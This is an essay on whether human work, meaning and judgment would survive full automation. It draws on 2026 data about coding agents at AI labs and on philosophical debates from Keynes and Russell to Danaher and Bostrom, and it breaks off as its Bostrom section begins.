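# Human Roles and Human Judgment in a Fully Automated Economy

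## What full automation means and which questions it raises

Full automation is a state in which machines do all, or nearly all, the work an economy needs. No economy is close to it. Machines have been taking over work for some 250 years, first physical labor and later routine calculation and record-keeping. So far, people have moved on to other work, much of it new. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) cites a finding that 63.5% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. The paper adds that no physical or economic law requires this pattern to continue. It would stop if machines could also do the new jobs.

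AI of that kind is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term has many definitions, but in the economic sense it means AI that can perform every economically useful task. Full automation means that AI actually does those tasks, so an economy could have AGI and still employ millions of people.

### What machines can do and what it pays to have them do

Early in 2026, Weave Robotics was shipping a laundry-folding robot, Isaac 0, to homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot costs about $8,000 and takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold common garments, and remote staff step in when it gets stuck, according to Jungco (2026), in *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*. At $25 an hour, the same money would pay a cleaner for 320 hours, or about six years of folding at an hour a week, and the cleaner could also do other housework. A commercial laundry that folds all day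 would recover the money much sooner if the robot kept pace.

A later model, Isaac 1, sells for $7,999 and does more, including making the bed and tidying away toys, though it does not load the washing machine. The Next Web's *Weave’s $7,999 Isaac 1 bets home robots don’t need legs or fingers* gives a price of around $20,000 for a rival, 1X's Neo. A human operator can still take over the Isaac 1 remotely for tricky jobs, so the household buys a little of a worker's time along with the machine.

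A task can thus be within a machine's reach for years before anyone finds it worthwhile to automate. Korinek and Juelfs make the distinction exact. Write the economy's output as F(ℓ, m), where ℓ is the amount of human labour and m the amount of machinery. Labour is *perfectly substitutable* if, whatever ℓ and m are, some extra quantity of machines Δm satisfies

F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m).

In words: send everyone home, add enough machines, and output does not fall. Price appears nowhere in this condition, which is close to AGI in the economic sense (with robot bodies included). For labour to be *economically redundant* in the strong sense, a second condition has to hold as well:

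Δm < c₀ℓ.

Here c₀ is the cost of keeping one worker alive, in units where one unit of machinery costs 1. The replacement machines now cost less than keeping alive the workers they replace, so nobody could live on a wage low enough to compete with them.

If the cost of replacing a worker starts at c_m and halves every two years until it reaches c₀, Korinek and Juelfs calculate that an economy would spend 2 log₂(c_m/c₀) years between the two conditions. A fall from an implausibly high $1 billion to $1,000 would take about twenty halvings, or 40 years. The halving rate is an assumption taken from the history of computer chips. Motors and grippers may well get cheaper more slowly, which is one reason to expect office work and housework to be automated on different timetables.

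### Tasks, jobs and roles

A task is a unit of work, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A machine can take over some of those tasks while people keep the rest. A hospital doctor, for example, reads scans, examines patients, explains results to families and trains junior colleagues. Software that reads the scans changes the job without ending it. The hospital may then employ fewer doctors, or the same number may see more patients. The job disappears only when no employer would pay a salary for the remaining tasks.

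A role is broader than a job because it includes any part that a person plays in an institution or in other people's lives, with or without pay. A bookkeeper has a paid role, while a singer in an amateur choir and the mother of a two-year-old have unpaid ones. Roles also differ in how much other people depend on them, since the child could not manage without his mother but the choir would manage without the singer. This dependence matters to several of the arguments about work, because people often say they would miss being needed.

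Human labour can also be essential but poorly paid. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which machines do everything except switch themselves on, so a worker has to do it every morning. Nothing runs without that worker, but an additional worker adds very little, and with the whole population competing for the work, the market wage falls below subsistence. So even if people always have something to do, they may not be paid enough to live on, and a guaranteed income would support them without making them needed.

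### How far automation has come by late 2026

The companies that build AI are a good place to look because they have the newest systems and staff who know how to use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how much the company's own research is sped up by coding agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step work by themselves. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

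These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not of all research. OpenAI also cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the rise could reflect people learning what to ask for. Success rates also varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such capabilities "jagged", meaning that leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones.

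The agents are also expensive. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Few occupations pay anything like that for a day's work, so whether automation is worth its cost is a question for software as well as for the laundry robot. OpenAI's staff evidently think the agents are worth having. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to them, though respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. The article also reports separate interviews, in which researchers complained about the agents' research judgment. They said that humans had come up with the ideas they were asked about behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, but that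 the company's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

At Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, the AI model Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic defines leading as completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure, which is a reason to treat it with caution.

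For work outside the AI companies, there are mostly forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

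People often quote the 2050 figure without the "supposing". Treating the medians as one person's forecast and multiplying by the 80% gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 and about 60% by 2065. The definition also falls short of full automation. It leaves out physical work, and a system could meet it while costing five times as much as the people it outperforms, in which case many employers would keep the people.

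The panel may have been too cautious, at least about software. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a programming task, measured in human working time, a model can complete with 80% success. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated it at 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

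Other groups give much earlier dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a set of forecasters, half of whom expected machines that do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", apparently including robotics, to exist by 2030. That is a harder test than the Forecasting Research Institute's. Most of these forecasters had some experience in AI, but few had more than five years of it, and people who choose to work on a technology may be inclined to expect a lot from it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none looked especially reliable. It seems fair to plan for a wide range of dates, which now includes the working lives of people already in their jobs.

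### Three questions, and a hospital

Full automation, or something close to it, would raise three questions. Would any work remain for people? Would that work, or a life without work, be meaningful? Should people keep certain decisions for themselves, even where machines decide better? Writers on the subject often move between these questions as if answering one settled the others.

A hospital whose AI diagnoses more accurately than any of its doctors might still have plenty of work for people. It might keep hiring them because a robot that can turn a frail patient in bed costs too much, because patients want a person beside them, or because the public thinks a person should do certain tasks.

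A separate question is whether the work would be worth doing for the person doing it. The hospital could keep every doctor on full pay and have them read out the machine's findings and sign them. They would have jobs and patients who were glad to see them, but little use for the skill they had spent a decade acquiring. Some would mind this badly, while others might be happy to work shorter hours. The question also applies to doctors who no longer have a post and must find company and a reason to get up somewhere else.

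Full automation also raises the question of who decides. Whether an 85-year-old patient should have a risky operation depends on both her diagnosis and what she wants from the years she has left. Even if an AI could predict better than she can which choice she would later be glad of, many people would say that the choice is hers. If they are right, a human keeps the decision, but this creates no job, because nobody pays a patient to decide. People could also keep their jobs while software makes the decisions. For example, a hospital might employ hundreds of nurses and porters but let software alone decide who gets the last bed in intensive care.

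It is also unclear how well people would make decisions after years of such help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 58.3% of experts expected AI to make people in the United States better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Among the general public, 36.9% expected this and 39% expected people to get worse.

An institution that wants to keep people involved can choose between two common arrangements. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve or make the decision before it takes effect. For example, an AI proposes a drug, and the pharmacy releases it only after a doctor signs. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when the AI orders the drug and a doctor at a screen can cancel the order. The Rundown AI relates an example from Anthropic in which Claude found a fault in a data pipeline, repaired it,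 tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer was in the loop, whereas the remote operator who can take over a laundry robot is on the loop.

The second arrangement is attractive because it saves a great deal of human time, but the worry is that people supervise less closely as a result. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, and a person supervising four agents cannot follow each one step by step. Being in the loop formally guarantees a person more control, but a doctor who has to give two hundred approvals in a morning may not be exercising much judgment either.

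### Five positions

There are five main positions in the debate over full automation. The first is that work is mainly a means to pay and products, so a society that can automate it should do so and share the proceeds. The second, argued by some philosophers and psychologists, is that a life in which nobody's work is necessary would lose something that leisure cannot replace. The third is that full automation is doubtful, because people would still want other people to do some work, however good the machines became. The fourth is that full automation is politically dangerous, because rulers and owners have had to bargain with people whose labour they needed and might stop listening to them once they no longer needed it. The fifth, which concerns decisions more than jobs, is that humans should make some decisions themselves even if machines would make better ones.

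A person can hold several of these views at once. Someone who thinks most paid work is drudgery and would be glad to see it end may still want to be tried by a human jury.

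## The case that work is mainly a means and should be automated

On this view, work has only *instrumental value*, which means it is worth having only for what it brings. It brings pay to the worker and products to everyone else. If machines made the products and people had an income without earning it, people who hold this view would find the end of work no sadder than the end of carrying water from a well. The income matters because none of them thinks that losing a job and its wage is good for anyone.

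### Keynes and Russell on leisure

The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during a slump, that living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, barring major wars and a large rise in population. Machines were destroying jobs faster than people could find new uses for labour, but he called this "a temporary phase of maladjustment".

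Keynes's forecast depends on a distinction between absolute and relative needs. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs only because they want to be above their neighbours. He granted that relative needs may have no limit, but he thought that absolute needs do have one, and that once people had met them they would prefer to spend their energies on something other than getting richer.

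Keynes was much less sure that people would enjoy their freedom from economic need. Mankind would face "his real, his permanent problem" of how to use that freedom. "We have been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy," he wrote, and he expected something like a general "nervous breakdown". He thought he could already see it among the wives of well-off men, who no longer had to cook, clean and mend and could find nothing more amusing to do. In his opinion, most of the idle rich had failed at leisure too. He expected people to get better at it with practice. In the meantime, they could share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, because "everybody will need to do some work if he is to be contented".

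Two years later, the philosopher Bertrand Russell was more critical of work in *In Praise of Idleness*. He wrote that workers rightly see it as "a necessary means to a livelihood" and get whatever happiness they have from their leisure. He thought the belief that work is a virtue began with warriors and priests who lived off what peasants produced. They first took the surplus by force, and later found it easier to teach the peasants that hard work was a duty.

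Russell's best-known example is a pin factory. Its workers make all the pins the world needs in eight hours a day, until an invention lets them make twice as many in the same time. Pins are already so cheap that hardly anyone will buy more. The sensible response would be for everyone to work four hours. Instead they all go on working eight, some employers go bankrupt, and half the workers lose their jobs. Total leisure is the same either way, but half the workers now have too much of it and no wage. The example leaves out that displaced workers have mostly found something else to make since then. Under full automation they would have nothing else to make, so the example fits a fully automated economy better than it fitted the economy of 1932.

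Russell admitted that someone used to long hours "will become bored if he becomes suddenly idle", but he blamed the long hours for this. He thought people spent their evenings at the cinema or watching football because work had used up their energy, and that with more rest and a better education they would take up active pleasures again.

Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour week by 2030, but it is still far off. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* (2012) attributes this partly to distribution, noting that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky, in *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves* (2019), complains that the debate about automation hardly mentions working less, because people assume that human wants are endless and that work is the main source of meaning. Machines that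 could give people more leisure have not been enough to bring it about, because someone also has to decide to take the gains as free time.

Neither Keynes nor Russell wanted to abolish work. Keynes kept three hours a day to satisfy "the old Adam", and Russell kept four, which he thought would be just enough to make leisure delightful. The case for automating those remaining hours needs a further argument.

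### Danaher's case against work

John Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, supplies one. Danaher, who teaches law at the university in Galway, holds that work is "bad for most people most of the time", in ways they do not always appreciate, and that society should hurry its end. He gives the steps in *The Case Against Work*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, and in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019). By work he means any activity that a person does for economic reward or in the hope of one. This covers a surgeon and an unpaid intern who hopes for a job, but leaves out a parent at home. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

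1. The labour market in most rich countries has settled into a pattern that is very bad for many people, and technology is making it worse.
2. Individual workers cannot escape this pattern by changing jobs, and employment law does not do enough to protect them.
3. People with a secure income would live better without the need to earn.
4. Automation can end that need.

So people should welcome the automation of work.

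The first harm Danaher describes is the power employers have over workers. Many low-paid workers put up with bag searches, drug tests and shifts that change at short notice, and the insurer Aetna paid its staff a bonus for proving that they slept enough. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, Danaher argues that such power takes away a worker's freedom even if her employer never uses it. If her boss could sack her on a whim, she will be careful what she says to him, however kind he is. Jobs have also become less secure, as companies outsource work such as payroll and security to firms that offer short contracts and few benefits. And work occupies people's minds outside working hours. Danaher's own contract pays him for 37.5 hours a week, but he feels guilty whenever he is away from his desk, and he sees students choosing hobbies to improve their CVs.

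Danaher calls these harms structural because they arise from choices that make sense for each person who makes them. A company saves money by outsourcing its payroll, and an employee gets ahead by answering emails on a Sunday. When everyone does the same, jobs become less secure and employees lose their free weekends. Danaher can therefore make his case without telling people who like their jobs that they are deluded. He says that they should care about workers who are worse off, that they might end up in the same position, and that a life arranged around being employable gives them little chance to imagine anything else.

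Danaher, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, argues that the right to quit and the law protect workers less than defenders of the system usually claim. Someone who quits a bad job generally has to find another, often on similar terms. Many workers do not know their rights or are afraid to use them, and many employers break the rules.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that life would be better without the need to earn. Danaher admits that anyone who rejects this claim could reasonably respond to bad jobs by slowing automation and improving the jobs. In *Why you should hate your job*, he grants that paid work lets people master skills and contribute to society, but calls the workplace "a second-rate forum" for doing so. According to Oxford Political Review's *Why Work?* (2023), he answers studies that find people cheerful and interested at work by arguing that people spend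 so much of the day there that most of their good experiences are bound to happen there.

That may be true, but it does not explain why unemployed people, who have far more free time, tend to report less company and less sense of purpose. Danaher could fairly reply that they are short of money and that everyone they know is out at work. His own worry is that people would have less to achieve, because he expects machines good enough to end drudgery to take over science and charity work as well.

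### Bad jobs or badly arranged jobs

Several of Danaher's critics accept much of what he says about jobs but reject his conclusion. *Envisioning the Future of Work* (Spencer, 2026) traces the disagreement to two old ideas of what work is. Economists have traditionally treated work as a "disutility", a cost that people bear for a wage, which would make any reduction in work progress. Sociologists and scholars of industrial relations think the costs depend on how a society arranges work, including who controls the pace and chooses the machines. They would give workers more say over technology, and hope for better jobs as well as shorter hours. Some well-known economists, such as Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, have also dropped the disutility view and now describe work as meaningful in itself.

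Deranty (2024) argues in *The case for work* that it is a mistake to use the way work is organised now as an argument for a society beyond work. *Post-work society as an oxymoron* likewise argues for transforming work, and adds that human societies could never do without it. This last claim is as much a prediction about technology as a point about value, and full automation would prove it wrong.

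The critics seem to be right about employers' power, which depends on workers needing the wage. If a warehouse worker had a guaranteed income she could live on, she could quit when her manager changed her shifts, and the manager would know it. Danaher's own proposal requires such an income, since he does not want anyone to starve after work ends. Once people had it, much of his complaint would disappear, whether or not anyone automated the warehouse.

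He could answer that only a highly automated economy could afford to pay everyone so much. That may be true, but then the reason to automate is to fund people's freedom to refuse bad jobs, and people with that freedom would not need to get rid of the good ones. Danaher doubts that they could choose which jobs to keep, because he thinks it unlikely that anyone can easily control which kinds of work machines take over. That is a serious reason to expect good jobs to disappear, but it doesn't show that losing them would be good.

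Danaher also seems too pessimistic about reform. According to Russell, the ordinary working day for a man in early nineteenth-century England was fifteen hours. At that rate, Danaher would have finished his contractual weekly hours by the middle of Wednesday. Machines made shorter hours affordable, but workers also needed unions and legislation to get them. Law can be good at solving the kind of problem Danaher describes. An employer who cuts hours alone may lose business to competitors, but has much less to fear if they all have to do the same. Danaher himself says it is "at least conceivable" that the system could be reformed.

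### Mechanize and the end of child labour

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, make a more optimistic case. They expect full automation to push wages down, possibly below what a person needs to survive, but still make most people much richer. People would live on investments, rent and government payments, which assumes that governments will keep redistributing.

Barnett and colleagues cite child labour as a precedent. In traditional farming societies, children helped from as young as five because their families were too poor to let them play. After the mechanical reaper, the combine harvester and the power loom arrived, families stopped sending their children to work as they grew richer, and governments built schools and outlawed most child labour. Barnett and colleagues think attitudes to adult work will change in the same way, and that future legal systems may treat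 human labour as "superfluous or even inhumane".

All three write for Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work, and the essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. They stand to gain if people see full automation as good. Their argument could still be right, but a reader should probably check its historical claims elsewhere before relying on it.

Two weeks earlier, their essay *The future of AI is already written* argued that full automation is inevitable and desirable. It also argued that automated research could find medical cures that extend billions of lives, which may be the best reason to want full automation soon. People who defend work for its benefits to workers tend to say little about the people it serves. If machines could cure a disease ten years sooner than human scientists, keeping the scientists in charge for the sake of their job satisfaction would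 be hard to justify to the patients.

The comparison with children has some merit. Russell writes that when people objected to the long hours of early industrial England, they were told that work "kept adults from drink and children from mischief". Hardly anyone would now say this about children, and the belief that adults would be unable to cope without jobs may not last either.

But the history is more complicated than the essay suggests. Russell also says that English children very commonly worked twelve hours a day in the early nineteenth century, when the country was already industrialising. So mechanisation alone did not end child labour, and many children grew up working before it ended. Barnett and colleagues concede that politics played a part and say that economic forces "ultimately enabled" the change. That is plausible, but it only means that a rich society can afford to release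 people from work.

Adults also differ from children in relevant ways. Children left work for school, which prepared them for adult life, including a job, whereas adults would leave it for whatever they liked, such as the games, puzzles, travel and study the essay suggests. The law protects children from work largely because they are in no position to judge the terms or refuse them. A fifty-year-old baker who likes getting up at four in the morning can judge the terms of her work and refuse them. A law banning her work as inhumane would be hard to reconcile with the essay's promise that people will spend their time as they wish.

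Barnett and colleagues also mention retirement, which is a closer precedent. As countries grew richer, they paid old people to stop working, but many pensioners can still work if they want to and can find an employer. This suggests that a rich society might give everyone the right to stop working without treating work as an abuse.

### Whether work can be separated from the rest of life

The case for automating work is simplest if machines can take over work and leave the rest of life much the same, with more free time. Danaher calls that hope naive, but his definition of work makes the separation look easy. Under it, gardening for a wage is work and gardening for pleasure is not, so it seems a society could abolish one and keep the other. But engineers automate activities regardless of why people do them. Once self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, a government may ban human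 driving, both for people who do it for a living and for people who love it. Some hobbies also depend on paid work. An amateur gardener relies on nurseries and on people who can tell her why her roses are dying, and most of them are available because gardening is a trade.

No list of tasks can define drudgery, because the same task can be drudgery one day and not the next. Someone may cook after a ten-hour shift only because she has to eat, then choose to spend Saturday afternoon cooking for friends. Even dull tasks can be worth doing, such as practicing scales to learn the violin.

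This objection is sound but easy to exaggerate. A machine that cooks does not stop anyone from cooking. People still play chess decades after computers beat the world champion, and they still knit jumpers they could buy. Problems arise when a hobby depends on a trade, or when amateurs have to share a road with machines. Some of those losses look manageable, since a town could keep a track open for people who like to drive.

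Unpaid work is a bigger difficulty. According to Boston Review, Helen Hester and Nick Srnicek, who favour a post-work society, argue in *After Work* that its supporters must address housework and care. Celentano (2023) points out that even if everyone had an unconditional income, a society would still have to share out fairly the necessary work that machines did not do, such as collecting waste and looking after people. If machines replace office workers before they can look after a toddler, which seems quite possible given the price of a laundry robot, the end of employment will give some people much more free time than others. Women would gain less because they do most of the unpaid work at home.

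The unhappy wives Keynes described do not fit Danaher's definition either, because they had no wages to lose. They had lost the cooking, cleaning and mending that their households once needed them to do, and plenty of money had not made up for it. Keynes was giving his impression of a social class, without data, but if he was right, a guaranteed income might not be enough for other people either.

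## The case that a life without necessary work would be less meaningful

The wives Keynes described had money and free time but still lacked something, and philosophers who worry about the end of work have tried to identify it. Some of their arguments would apply to anyone who lost a job today, while others assume machines far more capable than any that exist.

An invented case may help compare them. A fifty-year-old nurse has spent half her life on a heart ward. Machines now watch the patients, give the drugs and turn people in bed, all better than the staff did, so the hospital lets her go with full pay for life. She has lost no money, but has she lost anything else that would be hard for her to find again?

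### The goods of work

Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, list four things people get from work besides pay. Excellence means becoming good at something and using that skill to do good work. Social contribution means doing something useful for others. Community, in their sense, means doing things together with people on fairly free and equal terms, which rules out many strictly run workplaces. Recognition is the regard of other people. *On what we should get out of work (other than money!)*, a post about the article that one of the two wrote for the blog Justice Everywhere, suggests that people who have been out of work for a long time miss these things as well as the money.

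The nurse's work gave her skill, a way to help others, community and recognition. After 25 years she could tell from the doorway that a patient was getting worse. Most of her patients went home. She had the company of the others on the night shift, and strangers respected her when she told them what she did.

The goods of work often arrive together, but Gheaus and Herzog show that people can have some of them without the others. A lonely gravedigger does something society needs without company or praise. The young Karl Marx worked on hard ideas while isolated, unrecognised and unsure whether he would ever help anyone. People who make cheap ornaments in a small workshop may have excellent company and little else. Someone who loses a job may therefore find a good substitute for its company that does nothing to replace its skill.

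Gheaus and Herzog call work a "privileged context" for these goods, mainly because people have limited time outside it. Nobody can buy the goods, most adults have to earn a living, and someone with a full-time job and two children has few hours left to become excellent at anything else. They conclude that justice requires a fair distribution of chances to get these goods at work. They don't argue that people should keep working once they no longer have to, and they say that a basic income, paid to everyone whether or not they work, would significantly weaken the case for providing the goods through jobs, because people could afford to leave the labour market and look for them elsewhere.

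The nurse can join a choir for company, take up pottery, get good at it and enjoy her neighbours' praise for the bowls. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, agree that people with enough income and time could find excellence and community outside work, but they make an exception for social contribution.

Volunteers can contribute only where something useful is left for them to do. A nurse who lost her job this year could still contribute by volunteering, since plenty of patients need a lift to the hospital. But a ward whose machines do the job better than she can has no more use for her as a volunteer than as an employee. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns therefore count volunteering, housework and care as work, alongside paid jobs, and consider a future in which machines have taken over most of that too.

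### Being occupied and being needed

A person is occupied when she has something to do that holds her attention, and needed when other people would be worse off if she stopped. The choir and the pottery keep the nurse occupied, perhaps more happily than the ward did, but nobody will be harmed if she gives up the pottery.

A nurse's patients need her on the nights she works, because they might die if she went home early. This need is modest, and it is easy to exaggerate how much any employer needs a particular worker, since the hospital would find another nurse within a few months if she resigned. Machines that can take over at any moment remove even the patients' need for her on a given night.

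How much people care about social contribution is partly a matter of temperament. *Good Work* argues that many people want to spend some of their time actively doing good for others, and that this may be enough to make work a real good in their lives if the work is not otherwise bad. The paper criticises Gheaus and Herzog for failing to see how special this good is. It claims that, in most cases, people will want the self-realisation that work offers only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. That sounds right for nurses, but it is less convincing for a watchmaker who loves the craft and would make watches even if nobody else benefited from them.

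Althorpe and Finneron-Burns consider whether playing games could count as a contribution, as when someone takes a depressed friend out for a round of golf to cheer him up. They answer that contributing means doing things that people outside one's own circle depend on. Raising a child qualifies because society needs its children to be raised. Building houses as a game would not, because anyone who needed a house would have robots build it.

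They are right about the houses, but the golf is a harder case. The depressed friend needed somebody to ring him that morning, and he might not have got out of bed for a machine. He is only one man, not society at large, but each of the nurse's patients was also only one person, and it is hard to see why her help should count for more because they were strangers. Someone who wants to be needed may be content to be needed by six people she knows.

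Althorpe and Finneron-Burns also doubt that losing the chance to contribute would matter much in the long run. They argue that people value contribution because people now depend on one another's work. If machines ended that dependence, the ideal of contribution would lose its basis, and anyone who blocked the technology to protect that ideal might be forcing the values of one age on another. They think the same of the Marxist idea that producing things for one another is part of what makes people human, since some other feature could perhaps define us just as well.

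This may be true of people born into such a world, and Althorpe and Finneron-Burns say they are writing about the medium to long term. But it doesn't much help the nurse, who formed her idea of a good life on the ward. It doesn't quite settle the question for her great-grandchildren either, because people who don't want something only because they have never come across it may still be missing something.

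But a person can be needed only if someone else is in need. The nurse was needed because people had heart attacks, and she would have been ashamed to wish for more of them. Even if she has lost something real, that would be a very poor reason to keep the machines off the ward. It would be much better to look for other ways people could need her.

### What makes a result someone's achievement

John Danaher, who wants to see work end, has also helped to describe what its end might cost. With the philosopher Sven Nyholm he argues that automation opens "achievement gaps", which are places where people could once achieve something through their work and no longer can. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, examines the argument closely. On Danaher and Nyholm's account, how much of an achievement a result is depends on four things:

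1. how valuable the result is;
2. how far the person caused it;
3. what it cost her in effort, time or other commitment;
4. whether she did it voluntarily.

Suppose one night the nurse noticed that a patient was breathing oddly, although his readings were normal. She woke a doctor who didn't want to be woken, and the patient lived. This was an achievement on all four counts. The result was valuable, she caused it by judgment rather than luck, it took years of practice and an unpleasant five minutes with the doctor, and nobody made her do it.

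Danaher and Nyholm think automation threatens the first three conditions. In the nurse's last year on the ward, software raised the alarm and specified which drug to fetch. Patients still recovered, but her part had become less valuable because anyone could have fetched the drug. Her judgment no longer caused the recovery, and fetching the drug took very little effort. She still did it willingly, and this is the one condition that automation leaves mostly unchanged. Danaher and Nyholm worry most about arrangements like this, in which a person follows a machine's instructions. They worry less about people who direct the machines, though few workers may get those positions. Once the ward let the nurse go, she had no part in the recoveries.

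Scripter replies that a gap in one place may come with a gain in another. In what Scripter calls "achievement spread", software might give a doctor in rural West Virginia the diagnostic skill of a specialist in Boston. The specialist loses an advantage, but the rural doctor can save patients who would otherwise have died. In an "achievement swap", a machine takes over one task and frees people for another that is also worth doing well, as when cash machines left bank tellers more time to advise customers. An economist told Scripter that it "feels like a win" that statistics software has replaced difficult, tedious calculation with difficult, enjoyable thinking about models.

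These are good replies as long as people still have something hard to do. Scripter's rural doctor achieves something because diagnosis is only one part of a job that remains difficult. Scripter also imagines a technology that lets anyone cure any illness with a touch, and accepts that healing might then stop being an achievement because it would take no effort. He thinks medicine is nowhere near that point, at least in the near and middle term. Medicine would reach it under full automation, since the nurse would have no other task to switch to.

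Scripter also makes a fair complaint about one of Danaher and Nyholm's examples, a warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm. He says the worker has lost autonomy rather than achievement, since choosing one's own way round a warehouse was never much of an achievement. The same may be true of the nurse's last year of work. Some of what she hated about it was probably taking orders from a screen, which ended when she retired on full pay.

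The philosophers Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther go further than Danaher and Nyholm. As Scripter reports, they argue that full automation would also take away the chance to try. A person can't sensibly aim at a result she knows will happen just as well without her. If the nurse went back to the ward and took pulses all night while sensors recorded them more accurately, she would be making an effort, but it would be odd to say she was trying to help. Knell and Rüther call this a "striving gap".

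A volunteer who hopes to be useful can find meaning in trying even if she fails, but she cannot keep hoping once she knows that her turning up makes no difference. This counts against the common suggestion that the intention to help is what matters.

### Whether games can replace work

Danaher proposes that people withdraw from work into a world of games, which he thinks would let them reach a valuable form of human flourishing. A game here is what the philosopher Bernard Suits called "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she uses a club because golf requires that difficulty. In a post for IEET, a technology ethics institute, Danaher builds on the philosopher Thomas Hurka's analysis of why games are good. Hurka values games for their difficulty, so a game can be well worth playing even though its goal is trivial.

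Games meet most of the four conditions for achievement. A chess player wins by her own moves after years of practice, and nobody forces her to play. Her win still counts even if a computer plays better, because her aim was to beat a human opponent by thinking. Games restore the causal link and the effort that automation removes from work, but they cannot restore the valuable result. The nurse could spend her days in a perfect simulation of a heart ward and become a better nurse than she ever was, but no patient would be healthier for it.

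Danaher knows this, and he expects machines to take over science and charity work too. As Scripter reads him, that would leave people mainly beauty and play. Danaher also answers critics who think a life of games would be selfish and impoverished. He is describing the best life he thinks would remain, and it is better than the life many people have now. It might be enough for someone who mainly wants to be absorbed in something difficult.

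Knell and Rüther do not think that playing games gives life meaning. They retell the myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a rock uphill forever. If the gods had told him instead that the rock would roll back a million times and then stay at the top, he would have a reachable goal and an enormous unnecessary obstacle. He would be playing a game in Suits's sense, but his life would still seem pointless.

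The example is a little unfair to games. Suits's definition requires players to take part voluntarily, which Sisyphus did not, and pushing a rock is much duller than chess. People generally don't pity those who devote their lives to chess. But Knell and Rüther are right that difficulty alone is not enough, and playing chess doesn't by itself make anyone need the player.

They suggest two other sources of meaning. One is caring and teaching, which they assume machines without feelings could not fully take over. They propose expanding this work and dividing it into small part-time jobs so that everyone can do some. The other is understanding a scientific theory or a symphony that someone else produced, which takes more effort than the word "passive" suggests.

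A receptive life, such as one spent learning, has much to recommend it. A nurse whose work was automated could study the physiology she never had time for and understand why her patients breathed as they did, but the theory would be just as true if she never studied it.

Part-time caring is more promising, because lonely patients need somebody. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns distinguish functional care, such as washing and feeding, from affective care, such as listening to people and caring about them. They expect robots to learn most functional care but not affective care. They also point out that the two are hard to separate, since parents talk to a baby and look into her eyes while they change her. Nurses do much the same. If this is right, it was a mistake to think the ward could manage without its nurse. Its patients could still be turned without her, but they would lose the conversation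 she had with them while she turned them.

This reply has limits too. Knell and Rüther admit that the need for care is finite and that not everyone is suited to providing it. Creating care jobs for the sake of the people who do them could also harm the people they care for. If a government sends retired workers to sit with the sick for four hours a week, some of the sick will end up having to entertain their visitors. Even someone who wants to be needed may not want to be the only person providing care. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns regard the care that remains mainly as a burden, and they want people to share it equally, partly because women have done so much of it unpaid.

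### Bostrom's post-instrumental world

So far the nurse has lost only her work. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose needs human effort. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and thinks a good culture of leisure could deal with it. "Deep redundancy" is worse because it extends to leisure as well.

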